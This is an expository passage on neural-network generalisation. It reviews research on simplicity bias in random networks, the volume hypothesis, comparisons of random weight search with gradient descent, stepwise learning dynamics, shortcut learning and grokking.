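If the prior determines which functions a network learns, we should be able to predict the outcome of training without training the network. Mingard and colleagues tried this with Bayes' rule, which multiplies each function's prior probability by its likelihood, the chance that the function fits the training data. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m randomly drawn examples with probability (1 − ε)^m. For 64 examples, this probability is about 60 per cent if the function is wrong on one of 128 inputs, and about 0.1 per cent if it is wrong on 13.

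Nobody can carry out this multiplication for 2^128 functions one at a time, so they grouped the functions by complexity. For each level K, they took the prior probability P(K) that a random network lands on that level, and multiplied it by the average likelihood of the five functions at that level with the fewest errors:

P(K | data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m

The likelihood depends on the target and the number of examples, m, and peaks more sharply around the target's complexity as m grows. The network affects only the prior, which does not depend on the data. Mingard and colleagues compared the product of the two with the functions that a variant of stochastic gradient descent found from 1,000 random starts, for three targets and several training set sizes. This product reproduced the main features of the results for σ_w = 1 and σ_w = 8. It made little difference whether the average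 used one function per level or 50.

This is a striking success for such a crude formula, but it predicts only how complex the learned function will be, and the calculation requires knowing the target. The match also depends on gradient descent arriving at functions roughly in proportion to their prior, which needs its own evidence.

The seven-input system is tiny, so Mingard and colleagues also trained tanh networks on 1,000 handwritten digits and on 5,000 small photographs. Raising σ_w or adding layers again made the networks generalise worse. For the digits, they confirmed that random networks with a higher σ_w also produced more complex labellings. They couldn't calculate likelihoods for systems of this size, so the evidence here is that complexity and error rise together.

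All these experiments have another possible explanation. The spread σ_w determines both the prior and where training starts, so a chaotic network might do badly just because it starts at a complex function and stays nearby. Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) report evidence against this in *Neural Redshift*. They started gradient descent from weights that compute a complex function, in a network whose design favours simple ones, and training didn't end at a complex solution.

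### Designs that favour complex functions

Teney and colleagues investigated which parts of a network cause the bias. They gave random networks two real-valued inputs and evaluated them over a square grid, which turned each network's function into a greyscale picture. They measured the function's complexity by the frequencies of the waves that add up to the picture, the order of the polynomials that add up to it, and how well it compresses. The three measures agreed closely.

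Practically every random ReLU network produced a smooth, simple picture, whatever its depth and however large its weights. Such networks can also compute complex functions, but only with finely adjusted weights that random draws almost never produce. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped activation functions in place of ReLU, complexity rose steeply with depth and with the size of the weights. For example, doubling all the weights into a single ReLU unit doubles its output without changing the shape of its response, while larger weights into a tanh unit turn a gentle slope into a sudden step.

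Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also lowered complexity to some of the lowest levels for every activation rule. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer to a standard average and spread, removed the effect of weight size. Multiplying signals together, as attention layers do, raised complexity. Layer width had no effect on complexity.

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. Its weights are the strengths of waves of every frequency, so with random weights the pictures it produces look like white noise. Gradient descent can train it like any other network, but they found it practically useless. John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson have shown that even fairly conventional wide networks can give nearly independent outputs on different inputs if their activation function averages to zero, as tanh does and ReLU doesn't.

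These preferences carry over to trained networks. In one task, the input was a list of whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the network had to determine whether dividing their sum by M left a remainder of at most M/2. With a smaller M, the right answer alternates faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks learned the version with M = 10. With M = 7 and M = 4, they could fit the training examples perfectly but failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation rules learned all three versions after Teney and colleagues tuned a multiplier in front of the rule, and the best multiplier was larger when the answer alternated faster. Others failed at every setting, so matching a network's preferred complexity to the task helps but isn't enough.

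A bias towards simple functions can also favour the wrong function. Teney and colleagues trained networks on pictures of digits next to a strip of colour, where both the digit and the colour predicted the label. Networks with a strong preference for simplicity relied on the colour. Networks learned the digit best at an intermediate setting of the multiplier, and less well beyond it.

Most of these networks were very small, and some of the random weights were larger than those normally used to start training. Teney and colleagues reply that large signals inside a trained network have the same effect as large weights.

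### Transformers

Most language models use a design called the transformer, in which each position in a sequence can draw on information from the others. Teney and colleagues tested an untrained GPT-2, an early transformer from OpenAI. They drew random weights for it 1,000 times. Each time, they gave the model one random piece of text and had it repeatedly add the likeliest next piece until it had produced 100 pieces. The sequences were fairly compressible, as Goldblum and colleagues had also observed. Replacing GPT-2's usual activation rule with ReLU made them simpler, and replacing it with tanh or sine made them more complex.

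Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that random transformers also give the same answer after many small changes to their input. They define a string's sensitivity as the number of single-bit flips that change the network's answer. If a transformer has L layers, represents each position by D numbers, and has weights drawn uniformly at random, then with probability 1, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) strings of length N have a sensitivity of zero, once N is large enough. With the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, 12 layers and 768 numbers, the exponent is about 27. A function drawn uniformly at random has only one such string on average, and about 37 per cent of the time it has none, so the number of insensitive functions doesn't by itself explain the result.

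Parity has no strings of zero sensitivity, so the weight settings that compute it at every length have zero volume. The same is true of the function that returns the first bit and ignores the rest, which is about as simple as a function can be, measured by either program length or logical formula length. A random transformer's preference for insensitive functions is therefore not just a preference for short programs or short formulas.

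The theorem is about a single weight setting that must handle inputs of unlimited length with a fixed margin of confidence, and it implies little about ordinary lengths. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn the first-bit function at moderate lengths. They also learn majority (whether there are more ones than zeros), which has exponentially many strings of zero sensitivity, but they do not learn parity. The insensitive strings that the theorem guarantees are also a vanishing fraction of all 2^N strings. In experiments the bias was much stronger than the theorem requires, with sensitivities concentrated near zero for all four ways of drawing the weights. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) reports that trained transformers fail to learn some tasks with noisy inputs because of their bias toward simple functions.

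### Does the bias belong to networks or to their designs?

Mingard and colleagues say that networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor, while Teney and colleagues deny that they have any inherent simplicity bias. Distinguishing the probability of a single function from the total probability of all functions at a given level of complexity resolves much of the disagreement.

The coding-theorem argument applies to individual functions in every network whose layout has a short description, including the white-noise network. If such a network computes a function often, that function has a short description, so no particular complex function can be frequent. The white-noise network computes a complex function nearly every time, but almost never the same one twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues made a similar point about a shallow image network that, with random weights, produced complex labellings more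 often than simple ones. It could still produce each simple labelling more often than each complex one, since there are many more complex labellings.

Learning depends on the total probability of simple functions compared with that of complex ones. The chaotic networks learned poorly despite a factor of 10^25 in favour of the simplest functions, because the complex functions outnumbered them by more. Whether simple functions have the larger total depends on the activation rule, the residual connections, the normalisation and, for some rules, the depth and the size of the weights. So the simplicity that helps networks generalise comes from the designs people chose. Teney and colleagues suggest that these designs became popular because they worked on real data, which tend to have simple patterns. This is plausible, and it would make researchers' decades of trial and error part of the explanation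 for generalisation.

In these designs, random weights typically compute a simple function, so they are much more likely to match a simple set of labels by chance than a complex one. If random weights fit the training data with probability p, finding a fit takes 1/p draws on average, and for simple targets p can be large enough to make such a search possible. The volume hypothesis is the claim that generalising solutions fill most of the space of weights that fit the training data. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treats it as a consequence of this simplicity bias.

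## Random search for weights compared with gradient descent

If the volume hypothesis holds, nearly all weights that fit the training data generalise well, so gradient descent only has to find some that fit. A procedure called guess and check tests this directly. It draws all of a network's weights at random, checks whether the network gets every training example right, and repeats until one does. The weights of that network are a random draw from all those that fit the training data, weighted by the original sampling distribution. If networks trained by gradient descent do no better on new examples than networks found this way, they are typical of the networks that fit, at least in how well they generalise. If they do much better, gradient descent finds unusual weights among those that fit.

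The volume hypothesis can't be true of every task. As Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko point out in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, a training set alone doesn't determine which weights generalise well, because that also depends on the right answers for all the other inputs. When the labels are random, no weights generalise. The hypothesis concerns all the weights that fit the training data, whereas Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume around a single trained network.

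### Why guess and check can generalise

Let p be the probability that one random draw of weights computes the target function exactly. Such a draw always fits the training data, so guess and check needs at most 1/p draws on average. Because the draws don't depend on the data, this is like listing about 1/p functions in advance and taking the first one that fits. A function that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most e^(−εN). If N is somewhat larger than ln(1/p)/ε, probably no such function on the list will fit.

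Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, turn this into a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, guess and check returns a network with an error below ε if

N > [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

For example, if p is 2^(−1,000), about 14,200 examples are enough for an error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Nobody could run the search, which would take up to 2^1,000 draws, but the theorem is about the quality of what it would find. With twice as many examples, almost certainly fewer than one in 10^52 of the settings that fit the examples, by volume, have an error of 5 per cent or more.

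Buzaglo and colleagues show that p isn't too small if a much narrower network could have produced the labels. Suppose a wide network has n inputs, one layer of W hidden units and a single output, and every weight takes one of Q values, including zero. If a network with only w hidden units computes the target, the wide network computes it too when w of its units have the same weights as the narrow network's and all the others have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of those other units can take any values, so only nw + W weights are fixed, and p is at least Q^(−(nw + W)).

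With 784 inputs, ten hidden units in the narrow network and 1,000 in the wide one, the exponent is 8,840, although the wide network has 785,000 weights. Doubling the wide network's hidden layer adds 785,000 weights but only 1,000 to the exponent. This is the padding argument again, with idle units in place of idle bits. Each idle unit still adds one to the exponent, because its outgoing weight must be zero. In deeper networks an idle unit has many outgoing weights, so it adds more. Some common designs reduce this addition by giving each unit a single multiplier, because setting that multiplier to zero blocks everything the unit receives.

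These numbers are still large. If each weight has 256 possible values, the theorem requires about a million examples to guarantee an error below 5 per cent, while MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images. The true requirement may be much lower, because this estimate of p counts only one way for the wide network to compute the target. So the theorem shows how typical networks that fit the training data could generalise, but not that they do so with realistic amounts of data.

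Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, makes a related argument about random logical formulas built as trees of "and" and "or" gates, where simple functions can also be computed by many different trees. If the smallest tree for a function of n bits has L gates, a large random tree computes that function with a probability of at least ¼ × (8n)^(−L). The constants in the proof imply that guess and check, given a million labelled black-and-white pictures of 784 pixels each, would reach 95 per cent accuracy on any target function that a tree of up to about 5,800 gates can compute.

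These results assume correct labels and, apart from a version by Buzaglo and colleagues for networks with one hidden layer, a finite set of choices at each step. Real-valued weights are harder to handle because the exact copies of a narrow network have zero volume. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, get around this for deep ReLU networks by showing that moving every weight of a copy slightly doesn't change the function much. If a network of width w and depth d computes the target, a random network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error of at most about wdWD/n, ignoring constants and logarithms. Doubling W doubles this bound, even though it roughly quadruples the number of weights.

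Madhow and Wang also allow some wrong labels, which the network must still fit. Their proof adds a small component to the narrow network, which fits each wrong label with a narrow spike and leaves the function correct almost everywhere else. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the bound on the error is roughly Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound therefore guarantees nothing once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

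### A case where gradient descent is provably better

In the bound for one hidden layer, each extra hidden unit slightly raises the amount of data needed, so if the network keeps widening while the data stay fixed, the guarantee eventually disappears. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that in one simple setting the ability to generalise disappears too.

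The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from fewer measurements than the table has entries, which is possible because the table has low rank. In the simplest case, rank one, each entry is the product of one number for its row and one for its column. The "network" produces the table by multiplying several weight matrices together, optionally with an activation function between them. If this function is antisymmetric, like tanh, guess and check gets worse as the matrices get wider, until it does no better than a single random draw that ignores the data. This is because the entries of the random product become independent of one another in the limit of infinite width, so fitting the measured combinations of entries gives no information about the others. Gradient descent from small starting weights recovers the table, at least with two matrices and no activation function, where an earlier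 theorem guarantees it.

Unlike width, depth helps guess and check. The product of many random matrices is almost always close to rank one, so if the target has rank one, a random product that fits the measurements is probably right everywhere. Alexander and colleagues prove that the chance of failure falls in inverse proportion to depth. In experiments with five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check got better with depth and worse with width, while gradient descent did well throughout for the activation functions the theory covers.

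The theorem on width holds the required closeness of fit constant while the network grows, and it doesn't cover ReLU. The theorem on depth needs a target of rank one, which deep random products are already biased towards. Still, a single counterexample refutes the general claim that any method of fitting the data is enough for generalisation. It also shows that typical fitting networks generalise when their bias suits the target, which agrees with the evidence from untrained networks.

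### Do the two methods find the same functions?

Two equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. Valle Pérez and colleagues had already found, for functions of seven bits, that two variants of gradient descent reach individual functions about as often as random sampling does. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made the comparison on real images in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones, then recorded how it labelled 100 new images. They treated each of the 2^100 possible labellings as a function, repeated the training a million times from different random starts, and counted how often each labelling came up.

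Randomly drawn weights would never have fitted 10,000 labels, so they used a formula for the random-search side of the comparison. The outputs of a very wide network with random weights follow a joint bell curve, and the formula gives the new curve once the outputs on the training images are known. They drew a million labellings from this new curve.

The two methods largely agreed. Networks trained by gradient descent mislabelled 1.88 per cent of the new images on average, and the simulated random networks mislabelled 1.61 per cent. The methods had 913 labellings in common, which made up 97.7 per cent of the gradient descent runs and 99.96 per cent of the random draws. A few tens of labellings accounted for 90 per cent of each. A labelling's probabilities under the two methods usually differed by less than a factor of ten, while the average labelling has a probability of only about 10^(−30).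 Mingard and colleagues saw similar agreement with other image networks, a network that classified film reviews, and several variants of gradient descent.

This is good evidence, but the match over 10^30 functions is less detailed than it seems. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different images are nearly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling follows from how often each image is misclassified. The two methods therefore agree mainly about which of 100 images are difficult. The formula is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that it doesn't apply to practical ones.

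### Guess and check with real networks

Chiang, Ni and colleagues, in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, proposed the volume hypothesis in its present form and tested it by drawing weights at random, a method called guess and check. They also trained networks with several other methods that don't use gradients. The networks all generalised, and guess and check did about as well as gradient descent at the same loss, adjusted for the size of the weights. They concluded that the choice of optimiser is secondary.

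Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison and traced the result to the starting weights Chiang and colleagues had used for gradient descent. They used each method to find 2,000 networks that fit 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When the starting weights were random numbers between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, gradient descent averaged 83.6 per cent test accuracy, compared with 82.8 per cent for guess and check. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, gradient descent averaged 96.3 per cent. The accuracy of guess and check hardly changed, because rescaling a whole layer of a ReLU network doesn't change the predicted class.

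Large starting weights give large outputs. Once such a network classifies every example correctly, its loss is close to zero and gradient descent almost stops, even if the boundary between the classes runs very close to some examples. With smaller weights, training continues after the last error is gone and pushes the boundary away from the examples. Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted all the data. The networks' accuracy almost always improved, and they ended up no different from networks trained in the usual way.

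With 16 examples, networks trained by gradient descent are not typical of the networks that fit them. A typical network that fits the examples is wrong on 17 per cent of new images, more than four times as many as a trained one. A function drawn uniformly from all those that fit would be wrong on 50 per cent. Both the network's design and gradient descent improve on chance, and in this experiment the design accounts for more of the improvement.

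Part of the gap comes from which networks are compared. Guess and check accepts any network that makes no errors, while gradient descent continues toward a lower loss. A fairer comparison might use only networks that fit the data and whose boundaries are equally far from the examples. Chiang and colleagues intended their adjusted loss to do roughly this. When Peleg and Hein stopped gradient descent after a single pass through the data, the trained networks had about the same spread of adjusted losses as the random networks, but still generalised better at equal loss. So distance to the boundary doesn't explain the whole gap. The order in which gradient descent learns patterns may also matter.

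Wider networks generalised better after gradient descent, but width barely improved generalisation under guess and check and did not change the probability that a random network fitted the data. Deeper networks generalised worse under guess and check, and either worse or no better under gradient descent. The results were similar for three kinds of network and for both digits and photographs.

All of these results come from tasks with two classes and at most 32 training examples. Coin flips match 32 yes-or-no labels about once in four billion attempts, and each additional example doubles the number of attempts needed. Random networks may do better or worse than coin flips, but the number still grows exponentially. Testing the hypothesis with more data requires measuring the volume of fitting weights by some method other than random search.

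### Measuring the volume with methods from physics

Physicists have the same problem when they count the states of a material with a given energy, because some energies have vastly more states than others. They call the logarithm of this count entropy. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) applied one of their methods to a small network that had to separate the points of a spiral. Among weights with no training errors, those filling the largest volume had very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with the network's depth.

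In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended this approach to four tasks, including house prices and handwritten digits. At low training loss, the weights with the largest volume generally did as well as those found by gradient descent or better. This supports the volume hypothesis and suggests that gradient descent sometimes does worse than a typical draw. A follow-up, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reports that the largest-volume weights have a bigger advantage in networks that fit their training data long before they generalise. In those networks, gradient descent seems to get stuck at weights that fit the data but generalise badly, much as a liquid that cools too fast gets stuck as glass.

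The advantage was larger in narrow networks, however, and in one task it faded when the network was 1,000 units wide. Some of the networks were also very small. The one for handwritten digits had 362 weights and 250 training images, so the data constrained it tightly. It is therefore weak evidence about the usual case, in which weights greatly outnumber examples.

### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of training data explained the disagreement, since Peleg and Hein had used very little and Yang and colleagues more. They studied networks whose weights are all either +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. For each combination of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, they estimated g(A, Q), the number of settings with both. Among the settings that fit all the training data, guess and check would almost certainly return one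 with the test accuracy at which g peaks.

They estimated g with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from 2001. It is a random walk through the settings, and it begins with the same guess of g for every combination of accuracies:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights (between three and nine here) and compute the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with a probability of g(old)/g(new), or always if this ratio is above one, using the current estimates of g.
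3. Multiply the estimate for the combination where the walk now stands by a factor f, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f by its square root, and continue until f is almost exactly one.

If one combination contains a million times as many settings as another, an ordinary random walk would spend about a million times as long there. The visits become equal only when the larger combination's estimate is a million times the other's, so the estimates end up proportional to the true counts. To save time, Pakman and colleagues counted only settings with at most five training errors and with test accuracy in a ten-percentage-point band around the peak. They ran several walks in parallel on overlapping parts of this range and regularly exchanged settings between them. The longest run took 645 hours, with almost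 a billion steps per walk.

The base network had one convolutional layer, one hidden layer of 64 units and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had 76,282 weights and a wider one 151,862. The experiments compared random sampling with a form of gradient descent for binary weights, on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes. Each cell of the table gives the test accuracy in per cent, first for random sampling and then for gradient descent that uses the full training set at every step.

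| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 | 66.6 / 83.2 | 75.0 / 88.5 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 | 72.9 / 85.5 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 | 68.7 / 84.1 | 77.1 / 89.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 | 62.1 / 76.5 | 67.3 / 76.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 | 61.5 / 72.8 | 65.6 / 71.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 | 62.0 / 77.5 | 68.1 / 79.6 |

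For the base network on MNIST, the gap falls from 30.2 percentage points at 30 examples to 13.5 at 600, and it is smaller at 600 in all six rows. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the design of the network matters more as data increase. They think this reconciles the earlier experiments. Unlike in Peleg and Hein's experiments, random sampling did slightly better with the wider network than with the base one. The effect of depth was mixed.

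### What the remaining gap shows

The shrinking gap is weaker support for the volume hypothesis than it seems. If guess and check learns at all, its error goes to zero as data increase. The gap in percentage points can't be larger than that error, so it would have to shrink even if gradient descent kept a large relative advantage. The ratio of the two methods' errors avoids this problem. For the base network on MNIST, guess and check makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rises for the other two networks on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it falls for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

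Gradient descent also needs much less data to reach the same accuracy. In every row of the table, it does better with 300 examples than random sampling does with 600. The gap between the two methods shrinks mostly before 300 examples. Pakman and colleagues also trained the networks with small batches, which generally gave lower and more variable accuracy. With small batches, the gap to random sampling grew slightly between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six cases.

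The counts suggest that the trained networks are very unusual. The number of fitting settings falls off quickly on both sides of the peak, and faster with more training data. With 600 MNIST images, gradient descent on the base network ends up 13.5 points above the peak, outside the band that Pakman and colleagues counted. The share of fitting settings that do this well must be extremely small. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) says it is becoming increasingly evident that gradient descent behaves like uniform sampling from the fitting weights. That fairly summarizes Mingard and colleagues' results for very wide networks, but it doesn't describe these networks.

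The experiments also don't settle whether the amount of training data explains why the earlier results differ. Yang and colleagues used 250 images for their digit network, fewer than the 300 and 600 with which Pakman and colleagues still found clear gaps. The ratio of examples to weights may matter more than the number of examples. That would fit with the advantage fading in wide networks, but none of these experiments varies the ratio alone.

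These figures are hard to extend to large models. The binary networks have about 9 to 19 kilobytes of weights, while the largest language models have millions of times as many weights, each with far more than two possible values. Pakman and colleagues say they wanted to isolate a geometric effect, not to model modern training. Six hundred examples are also only one per cent of MNIST, and we can't tell from the trend between 30 and 600 what happens at 60,000. The gap between random search and gradient descent could close, or gradient descent could keep making half as many errors at every size.

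Language models usually finish training without predicting every word of their training text correctly. One would therefore have to compare a trained language model with all the weights that reach the same loss, instead of with the weights that fit every example. Whether the model is typical of those weights could depend on how low the loss is.

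## What training learns first, and when it passes over the simplest rule

Gradient descent usually found better networks than random search did, and one possible reason is the order in which it learns patterns. Researchers study this order by building their own tasks, so they know in advance which rules would solve a task and which of those rules are simple.

### Simple parts come first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer ReLU network to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the slow waves first, even when the fastest wave was ten times as high as the slowest. When they moved the weights of trained networks in random directions, the fast waves deteriorated much sooner than the slow ones. They infer that fast waves come from only a small volume of weight space, so the functions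 a network learns early may also be the ones that fill a lot of that space. However, a fast sine wave takes no more code than a slow one, so a function that is learned early doesn't necessarily have a shorter program.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, looked for a similar order in real pictures by comparing networks with a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the pixels and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. One task was to sort small photographs of ten kinds into two groups, the first five kinds and the last five. When the network first matched the linear classifier's accuracy, the classifier explained 80 per cent of the information that the network's answers gave about the labels. A random classifier of equal accuracy explained only 31 per cent. The network kept what it shared with the linear classifier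 even after it had fitted every training example. Because the linear classifier also generalises, this overlap accounts for part of the network's success on new pictures.

### Learning in steps

During training, the loss often stays level for a long time, drops suddenly, and levels off again. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) explain this pattern with saddles, which are points in weight space where the slope of the loss is zero but moving in some directions lowers it, as at a mountain pass.

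Copying a unit in a small network and splitting its outgoing weight between the two units gives a larger network that computes the same function. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the small network's loss has zero gradient, the larger network's loss does too. So the weight space of a large network contains the zero-gradient points of every smaller one, and under mild conditions those that leave some error are saddles. The paper also proves that two units with equal weights receive equal updates and so stay equal, which lets a large network keep behaving like a smaller one. These theorems cover fully connected, convolutional and attention layers, including those in deep networks.

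The theorems don't show that training moves from saddle to saddle, so Zhang and colleagues also analyse two kinds of two-layer network that start from very small weights. In linear networks, the weights at first grow exponentially, and fastest in the direction where inputs and outputs correlate most strongly. If the weights start at 0.0001 and the second-strongest correlation is half the strongest, the second direction has only reached about 0.01 when the first reaches 1. In the other kind, which includes a simplified form of attention, a unit grows faster the larger it already is. In the simplest case, a unit's growth rate is the square of its size, so a unit that starts at 0.001 reaches 1 while one that started at 0.0009 is still below 0.01. In both kinds, the network usually adds one component at a time, and the loss drops with each addition.

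A function is "simple" here if a network of this design needs few components to represent it. Zhang and colleagues count hidden units, convolutional kernels or attention heads, depending on the design. For a two-layer ReLU network with one input, this means counting the kinks in the curve. A zigzag with a thousand equal teeth is very complex by this measure, though one line of code can describe it.

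In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) predict the order, timing and size of the drops in loss in two-layer networks. Units with weights near zero slowly turn toward whatever error the active units have left. The first to grow large becomes active, the active units readjust together, and the cycle repeats. Kunin and colleagues prove that this description becomes exact for one very simple type of linear network as the starting weights shrink to zero. In *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) prove that the best direction for leaving the first saddle favours simple weights in the deeper layers.

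In simulations, many deep networks also learn in steps, but nobody has a general proof. Zhang and colleagues expect no such steps from networks with large random starting weights, and probably none from most tanh networks.

A stage of learning takes much longer when the network must find several inputs at once. Suppose each input is +1 or −1 and the target is x₁x₂x₃, the parity of three inputs. Knowing only one or two of them doesn't help predict the answer. The target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is longer to write down, but a network can find x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃. In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) define the leap as the largest number of inputs that a network must add at once. They conjecture that with d inputs, learning time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), and they prove a version of this for some two-layer networks. With 100 inputs, that is about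 a million steps for the shorter target and 10,000 for the longer one, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes experiments on parity that agree with this. The time needed rises steeply with the number of inputs involved, and the loss curve shows no sign of progress until late.

### When a simple feature displaces a better one

If a simple feature already predicts the labels, training may never learn a more complex one. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets to test this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020). In one, each example has 50 coordinates. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, or slabs, so separating them takes four thresholds. Every coordinate predicts the label perfectly by itself.

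Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of some coordinates among the examples to find out which coordinates a trained network used. Shuffling all 49 slab coordinates made no difference, but shuffling the single simple coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The result was the same with 249 slab coordinates. In another dataset, each picture showed a handwritten 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

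They then made the simple coordinate unreliable, so that it could predict only 95 per cent of labels, and gave the other coordinates seven slabs each. Each of those other coordinates could still predict every label on its own. Networks trained without the simple coordinate learned the slabs from the same number of examples and reached 100 per cent accuracy on new data. Networks trained with it ignored the slabs and reached about 95 per cent. Their accuracy on the training examples was 98 to nearly 100 per cent, so they had memorised most of the exceptions to the simple rule instead of learning a slab rule, which had no exceptions. Searching over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings of gradient descent didn't help.

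Networks can also rely on a feature because it is easy to extract from the input. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) varied how easily networks could extract each feature and how well it predicted the label, and found that networks can favor an easily extracted feature over one that predicts the label better. Its theory implies that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units has this bias and a linear one doesn't.

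### Paying for a rule with data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose a way to calculate when a network should switch features. They compare learning to sending someone the labels for a set of inputs as briefly as possible. The message has two parts. The first describes a rule, and the second supplies whatever information about each label the rule leaves open. For N examples, the average total length in bits is

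C + N × h

where C is the cost of describing the rule and h is the average number of bits per label that the rule leaves open. The best rule is the one with the shortest total, so a costly but accurate rule eventually overtakes a cheap one.

In their main experiment, a network must say whether a handwritten digit is at least 5. In one version, the digit's shape always gives the right answer, while its colour matches the answer in 75 per cent of pictures. Someone who knows only the colour still needs 0.811 bits per label. Suppose, for illustration, that the colour rule costs 50 bits and the shape rule 2,000. Simply listing the labels costs one bit each. The totals in bits are then:

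| Examples | List the labels | Colour rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 131 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 861 | 2,000 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,106 | 2,000 |

Listing the labels takes the fewest bits up to about 265 examples. The colour rule takes the fewest from there to (2,000 − 50)/0.811, or about 2,404 examples, and the shape rule after that. A better shortcut delays the switch to the intended rule. If the colour matched 90 per cent of the time, it would leave only 0.469 bits per label to specify, and the shape rule would not take fewer bits than the colour rule until about 4,158 examples.

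This calculation may also explain the behaviour of the networks with the unreliable coordinate. That coordinate gives no information about the label for one example in ten, which leaves an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits per example. A slab rule can therefore save only a tenth of a bit per example, compared with a full bit when the coordinate is absent, so it needs about ten times as many examples to offset the bits needed to describe it. A dataset could be large enough for a network to learn the slabs on their own but far too small to make them worth adding to the coordinate. When the coordinate is perfect, the slabs save nothing, however much data there is.

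Nobody can compute the shortest description of a rule, so Marty and colleagues estimate C from how quickly the network learns the rule. They scramble all the other features, train the network on larger and larger samples, and add up how many more bits it takes to encode new labels with the partly trained networks than with the fully trained one. A rule has a low C if this particular network can learn it from few examples, whether its K is high or low.

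They then trained networks on all the features together and recorded the amount of data at which the networks began to depend more on one feature than on another. The theory predicted these switching points from how the network learned each feature separately, and across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks changed over gradually, though, whereas the theory predicts a sudden switch. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the features were easy to separate, so the theory still needs testing on tasks where many partly useful features overlap.

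In another version, more data made the network stop using the intended rule. Marty and colleagues flipped 15 per cent of the labels, so the digit's shape could predict only 85 per cent of them. Colour could predict every label, but the link between colour and label was reversed in half the pictures. A strip of pixels at the edge showed which way the link ran, and to read it the network had to memorise 100 random patterns. With a moderate amount of data, the network used the digit's shape. With more, it switched to the strip and the colour, which predicted the labels better but would fail on pictures with unfamiliar strips. Raising the number of patterns delayed the switch.

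### Memorising first and generalising later

In the example with colours and shapes, memorising the labels is the simplest solution when data are scarce. Some networks memorise first even when they have enough data to find a general rule, and find that rule much later. This is called grokking. It usually appears in small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo 113. The network soon gets every training example right while failing on new ones. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) reports that the network often needs tens or hundreds of thousands of further steps before it suddenly gets the new ones right.

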